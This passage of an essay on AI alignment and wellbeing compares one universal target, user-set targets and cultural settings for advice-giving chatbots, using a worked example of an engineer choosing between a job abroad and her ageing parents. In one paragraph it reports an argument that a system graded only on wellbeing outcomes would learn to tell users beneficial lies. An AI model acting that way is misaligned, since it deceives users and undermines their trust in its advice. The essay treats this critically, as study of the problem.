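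But the profile also pulled the answers towards the average for the person's group. Zhong and colleagues counted how often a model's answers were closer to that average than the person's real answers were. Answers from another member of the same group were closer about half the time. When the models were given a profile, GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81 per cent of people, and the largest Qwen model's were closer for 83 per cent. The researchers call this "alignment by stereotyping".

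Any sensible forecaster would do something similar. If all we know about a woman is that she is 45, has a degree and lives in Asia, our best guess at her values is close to the average for such people, and her real values will usually be further from that average than our guess is. This can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller Qwen model moved towards group averages even though the profile made its answers less accurate. Still, a better model with the same profile would probably also give typical answers, since the profile doesn't include how the woman differs from others like her.

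Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation in which the person asked for advice about a career or investments. This made GPT-5.1's answers less stereotyped, and they were closer to the group average than the person's own for only 32 per cent of people. But they matched the person's values less well than with the profile, and slightly less well than with no information at all, perhaps because people reveal little about their views on religion or divorce when they ask about investments.

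### Whether people find adapted advice helpful

Jeripity Venkata relied on AI judges, and Won measured the wording of the advice and which actions the models chose. Neither study shows whether the people asking would have found the adapted advice helpful or patronising. For example, a Nigerian woman who wants to keep her job after marriage might welcome advice that is more individualist than her country's average.

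Some evidence comes from chatbots designed for a particular community. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a review, describes a Thai chatbot for older people that drew on Buddhist principles and traditional idioms, which made users trust it more. In Peru, designers worked with Quechua-speaking adolescents to build local ideas into a chatbot. The review also reports that users quickly abandon chatbots that have only been translated. The designers of the Thai and Peruvian chatbots learned about each community from its own members, which is very different from adding "I am from Thailand" to a prompt.

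People's opinions of AI support also vary between countries for reasons unrelated to adaptation. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven Western countries about emotional support from AI. People in the United Kingdom and the United States saw more benefit in it than people in continental Europe did, and the Dutch saw the least. The Dutch may get less from it, or they may give high ratings less readily.

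Trust and continued use are also poor measures of wellbeing. An older man in Thailand might trust a chatbot that quotes Buddhist teachings and talk to it every evening, but still be as lonely as before. To find out whether the chatbot improves wellbeing, researchers would have to give similar people different versions of it, or none, and ask months later about their health, their friendships and how they felt.

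## One wellbeing target, personal targets or cultural settings for AI

To find out whether a chatbot improves people's lives, researchers have to say what would count as an improvement. Developers face the same problem when they build a chatbot. A system's wellbeing target is the account of wellbeing that its developers train, instruct or test it to promote. Developers can choose one target for everyone, let each user set a personal target, or use a different target for each culture.

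Suppose the engineer had asked a chatbot before deciding: "I have an offer of a much better job abroad, but my parents are in their seventies. Should I take it?" The chatbot would need different information to answer her under each design.

| Design | Who sets the target | What the system needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One target | The developer, perhaps with advice from experts or the public | How each choice would affect her health, relationships, work and so on |
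| Personal target | The user | The same facts, and how much each of these things matters to her |
| Cultural setting | A developer, government or community | The same facts, which culture she belongs to, and what people in it value |

### Pluralistic alignment

Much of this debate started with Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Developers often train models by having people compare answers and then rewarding the kind of answer that people prefer. Sorensen and colleagues objected that this fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They described three ways a model could reflect disagreement instead:

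- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents every reasonable answer. (The "Overton window" is the range of views that the public finds acceptable.) It would give the engineer the case for going, the case for staying, and perhaps the case for going for two years.
- **Steerable pluralism:** The model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a Confucian one.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. If 70 per cent of people in her country would tell her to stay, so would 70 per cent of the model's answers.

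Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but bad for giving advice, since two engineers with the same parents, offers and values could get opposite answers by chance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, because models often give opinions confidently but inconsistently, and these opinions sway people. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. By their definition, an answer can qualify as reasonable because large parts of the population agree with it, so "unmarried daughters shouldn't live alone" would qualify in some places.

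Personal targets and cultural settings are both forms of steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment with particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can respond to a perspective without representing it faithfully. If a model gives more collectivist advice to users who say "I am from India", that shows only that it responds. Even a faithful answer may not be good for the user, because a model could reproduce exactly what the engineer's grandmother would say and she could be wrong.

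### One target for everyone

The case for a single target is strongest where basic needs are at stake. A system with one target can warn a maid from Manila and a banker from Zurich against an employer who keeps workers' passports, without first finding out what people in either culture think of obedience. Outsiders can also audit it fairly easily by submitting the same case under different names and nationalities and checking that everyone gets the same protection. If targets vary, an auditor who finds that two users got different advice can't easily tell whether the system adapted to them or discriminated against one of them.

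But the engineer will probably be safe and well fed whether she goes or stays. To advise her, the system has to weigh her career against her family, and if it uses the same weights for everyone, it imposes somebody's ideal. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that averaged preferences can favour individual autonomy over collectivist norms in such conflicts. They cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile was a hybrid that matched no real population, so an average may suit nobody.

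Defenders can reply, like parametric universalists, that such a system might still advise staying if old people depend on their children for care, and going if the state provides it. This answers part of the objection, but not the part about two women in the same circumstances who care about different things. Defenders could also limit the target to a minimum that the system protects for everyone.

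### A floor of competence and honesty

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend a fixed floor with room for pluralism above it. Their floor is competence at solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, rather than a standard of wellbeing. Above the floor, they want systems to adapt their language and manners to the user, and also the substance of their advice where reasonable people differ. They consider career guidance incompetent if it assumes a collectivist user has individualist values.

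A system built this way would give the engineer accurate information about visas and the cost of care, and refuse to help her forge a reference. It would not decide for her whether her career matters more than living near her parents.

Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that their floor is itself a product of the Western Enlightenment. They accept that their defence of it comes from a tradition, but reply that each item is judged by something other than popular preference, such as reality for accuracy and outcomes for competence. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because an outcome is only a success relative to some goal. Kazeev and Phan say that the outcomes that count depend on the user's goal, so their position on wellbeing is close to a personal target with limits on how the system may pursue it.

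Kazeev and Phan point out that any system graded only on wellbeing outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies. If people who stay near their parents tend to end up happier, such a system might exaggerate how soon the engineer's parents will need care. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such lies however much she gained, and allow only what an honest doctor might do, such as choosing what to emphasise and when to raise it.

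Kazeev and Phan's floor does less to protect people from harmful customs. They cite estimates that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They don't want AI systems to endorse this view where it is common. But parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness doesn't prevent a system from helping them do it. Accuracy requires the system to say that hitting harms children, but this is a reason to refuse only if children's wellbeing matters. Kazeev and Phan have separate safety rules for requests that are legal but harmful, but they seem to need a floor of wellbeing as well to justify those rules.

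### Targets that users set

Personal targets are better for dissenters. Most disagreement about values is between members of the same culture, so what the engineer says about herself should be a better guide to her values than what her compatriots say about themselves.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also help people to flourish. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* calls for this support to be plural and "user-authored", and contrasts "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user authorises a system to help her act on her own higher-order goals. For example, the engineer might ask an assistant to remind her, whenever she gets excited about salaries, that she promised herself to see her parents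 every month. If the developer had chosen that goal for her, that would be technocratic imposition.

A system that learns Amina's target from the answers she likes may flatter her. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that what people prefer often differs from what is good for them, and give flattery as an example. Adaptive preferences are a harder problem. Amina defers to her in-laws, and might ask for help becoming more obedient to them. If the system helps her, it may make it harder for her to live any other way.

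Laukkonen and colleagues propose giving more weight to people's considered goals than to their impulses, and checking over time whether a system builds their abilities or makes them dependent. Since long studies are hard to run, they suggest watching for early changes in users' autonomy, competence and relatedness. This would help detect flattery. But users would then no longer set the whole target, because someone who sincerely wanted an assistant to run his life would still score badly.

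Laukkonen and colleagues also say that organisations can base their systems on values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and belonging to a moral community. They admit that not everyone accepts even these. So their user-authored flourishing has a universalist core, although they reject any single ideal of the good life. They leave open the question that matters most for Amina, which is when a system may resist what a user wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing.

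Many users will also never set a personal target. A man who asks at midnight how to calm his confused mother won't want to describe his idea of a good life first.

### Cultural settings

A system that knows almost nothing about a user has to make assumptions. If developers don't choose a cultural setting, the system will tend to make the assumptions most common in its training data, which are also a cultural setting. Kazeev and Phan give the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable but doesn't say which country she is in. A model that assumes American law without telling her may give her a wrong answer.

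Much of what a system should know about the engineer's culture concerns her circumstances rather than her values. These circumstances include whether old people in her country usually have pensions, what home care costs, and how neighbours treat parents whose children have left. A universalist would want a system to know this as much as a relativist would.

Cultural settings risk stereotyping people. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) criticise developers who use categories such as nationality or religion as a substitute for culture. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. Similarly, if the engineer writes, "My parents say I should go", the system can't tell from her nationality whether they are giving her their blessing,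 testing her loyalty, or offering a sacrifice that they expect her to refuse.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that a model can't be culturally aligned in general, but a particular answer can be if it responds to the cultural meaning of what the user wrote. This is a good argument against a fixed setting for each country. It is weaker against using culture as a starting point, because a system has to know what the parents' words could mean before it can ask the engineer what the parents meant.

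Cultural settings can also make a system favor local authorities. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, Chinese law requires generative AI to align with "core socialist values", which the Communist Party sets. Settings based on common practice have a related problem. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. A system that followed local practice would help users get jobs this way, which would disadvantage applicants without connections. Kazeev and Phan note that people use *wasta* because their institutions work badly. The prevalence of a practice is therefore weak evidence that people value it.

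Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities write their own settings and let people leave the ones they dislike. They imagine citizens' assemblies and a market in which, for example, parents could buy a home-schooling package from an educational charity. Freedom to leave protects adults who choose their own software, but not a child whose parents bought the package, and it wouldn't protect Amina if her in-laws controlled her phone. Communities' settings would be much safer if every user could see them and turn them off.

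### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about wellbeing

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and not just their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Users may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. But if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should show that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

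Claude is supposed to avoid imposing its own idea of what is good for people by drawing on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. Askell and colleagues write that people often see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting someone's growth as signs of care. These are ways of treating a person rather than components of a good life, so people with very different ideals could agree on most of them. Moralizing is a less neutral example, since a user who goes to her elders for moral instruction may not find it disrespectful.

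A critic in Lawfare calls Anthropic's constitution "aggressively 'WEIRD'" because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, recommend that Anthropic base its ethical terms on human rights law. Human rights declarations have a wider basis than one company's document because governments have negotiated and endorsed them. But they would work better as a minimum standard for wellbeing than as a complete target, because they give little guidance on personal choices such as whether to take a job abroad.

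OpenAI publishes a similar document, the *Model Spec*. The first principle in the 2025 version was to maximise users' autonomy as far as this was safe and feasible. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own, and gives OpenAI's respect for human autonomy as a reason.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency and care come close to wellbeing, which is not one of the five. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances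 of the people affected and following relevant social norms. A new part of the document explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what a user wants.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the new version, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

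Both companies lean towards personal targets within fixed limits. OpenAI's mention of social norms leaves some room for culture, but following a norm of politeness is very different from giving family more weight because the user is Indian.

### Combining a floor, a default and what the user says

Developers don't have to choose just one design. A system could protect a floor for everyone, start from the average weights in the user's culture, and revise them as it learns about her. Statisticians have a standard formula for this kind of revision:

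personal weight = (1 − L) × cultural average + L × estimate from the user

L = T ÷ (T + S/n)

L, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how far the system moves from the cultural average towards what the user seems to think. T is the variance in weights between people in the culture, S is the variance of the noise in one observation of the user, and n is the number of observations.

Suppose that when career and family conflict, people in the engineer's country give family an average weight of 0.6 and career 0.4. These weights vary between people, with a variance T of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). A single remark, such as "I've worked for this since I was sixteen", is poor evidence of the engineer's own weights, so S = 0.16. Her first four remarks suggest an average weight of 0.2 on family. Then S/n is 0.16 ÷ 4 = 0.04, L is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, and her estimated weight on family is 0.4,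 halfway between 0.6 and 0.2.

The table shows how the estimate changes if further remarks keep pointing to 0.2. The last three columns give the typical error of each method.

| Remarks | L | Estimated weight on family | Error using culture only | Error using remarks only | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
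| 16 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The cultural average is a much better guide to the engineer's weights than one remark is, but a much worse guide than sixteen remarks. Using both the average and the remarks is better than using either alone. The AI should therefore rely more on the average at the start of a conversation, as defenders of cultural settings argue, and more on the remarks later, as defenders of personal targets argue.

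The system should drop the cultural average more slowly when people in the culture agree more. If T were only 0.01, L would be 0.2 after four remarks instead of 0.5. Asking a direct question can speed this up. With the original T, if the engineer's answer had a noise of only 0.04, L would reach 0.5 after that one answer, as it does after four stray remarks.

The formula assumes that the errors in Amina's remarks are independent and cancel out in the long run. Four remarks on the evening after a quarrel with her father provide little more information than one. And if she has learned to say that deference matters most to her, a hundred conversations may only narrow the system's estimate around a weight she would reject if she had real alternatives, because more data reduces noise but not bias.

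This is one reason to keep the floor outside the formula. Another is that a weighted sum can hide a very low score, and Bao and colleagues recommend hard constraints for such cases. In advice about jobs abroad, the floor might require a system to point out threats to the user's health, safety or freedom to leave, however much she wants the job. It might also forbid the system to help anyone force her to go or stay. Doyal and Gough's list of intermediate needs would be a reasonable starting point for defining the floor.

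The combined design also fits one side of the dispute about wellbeing, the view that a person's own values determine how much each good counts for that person, above a minimum that everyone needs. As n grows, L approaches 1 and the cultural average loses its influence, because the design uses it only as evidence about the engineer's own weights. A strict relativist would keep the culture's weights however much data the system had about her. Her old professor would also object, because he thinks achievement counts whether or not she values it.

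### Answering the engineer

Suppose taking the job would score the engineer's life 9 out of 10 for career and 4 for family, while staying would score it 5 and 8. If the weight on family is w and the weight on career is 1 − w, taking the job scores 9(1 − w) + 4w and staying scores 5(1 − w) + 8w. Taking the job is better if w is below 0.5.

| Design | Weight on family | Going | Staying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
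| One target that favours careers | 0.3 | 7.5 | 5.9 | Go |
| Cultural setting | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 | Stay |
| Personal target, from four remarks | 0.2 | 8.0 | 5.6 | Go |
| Combined design, after four remarks | 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | Go |

If a system gave her only the last column, she would not see how uncertain the result was. Even in the combined design, the estimated weight of 0.4 has a typical error of 0.14. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 24 per cent chance that her real weight is above 0.5 and that staying would be better for her, so a confident "Go" would be bad advice for about one in four users like her.

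The system could do better by asking who would look after her parents and how often she could come home. Suppose her brother lives next door to them, and her new employer would pay for a flight home every month. The family score for going might then rise from 4 to 7. Going would then be better unless her weight on family was above 0.8, which is very unlikely given what she has said. Even the cultural setting would favour going, so the system would no longer need to guess at her values to settle the question.

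Her answer might instead be that her father has dementia and nobody else can care for him. Staying might then be better for her, but her father's needs also matter in their own right. A system that considered only the user's wellbeing would count his needs only as far as they affected hers. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the interests of people other than its users where they are relevant.

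Sometimes the facts don't settle the choice, and the system has to ask about her values. "How much does your family matter to you?" is a poor question, because almost everyone says "a lot". The system would learn more by asking what she would regret in ten years if she went, and what if she stayed. It could also ask whether her parents meant it when they told her to go. Every design can use her answers about the facts, but a system with a single target or a fixed cultural setting can't use her answers about how much things matter to her.

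Asking takes the user's time, so a system should ask only when the answer might change its advice. If the engineer asks which visa she needs, her idea of a good life is irrelevant. When a request leaves out something important, Kazeev and Phan prefer a clarifying question to a guess based on the user's language or location. Askell and colleagues likewise want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

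Common tests may discourage models from asking questions. Bao and colleagues argue that when a test scores a single reply, a model that asks a question can look less helpful than one that answers at once. They wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 per cent of the replies handled the difficulty well, and 27.2 per cent did so at least partly. The researchers made the prompts difficult on purpose, so models probably do better with ordinary requests.

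Some users will still want the system to choose for them. If the engineer answers the questions and then asks what it would do, the system could tell her it leans towards going, because her brother is nearby and she has wanted this work for years. It could add that it would lean the other way if her parents' health got worse or she found she dreaded leaving. She would then have a recommendation and could see whether any of its assumptions about her were wrong.
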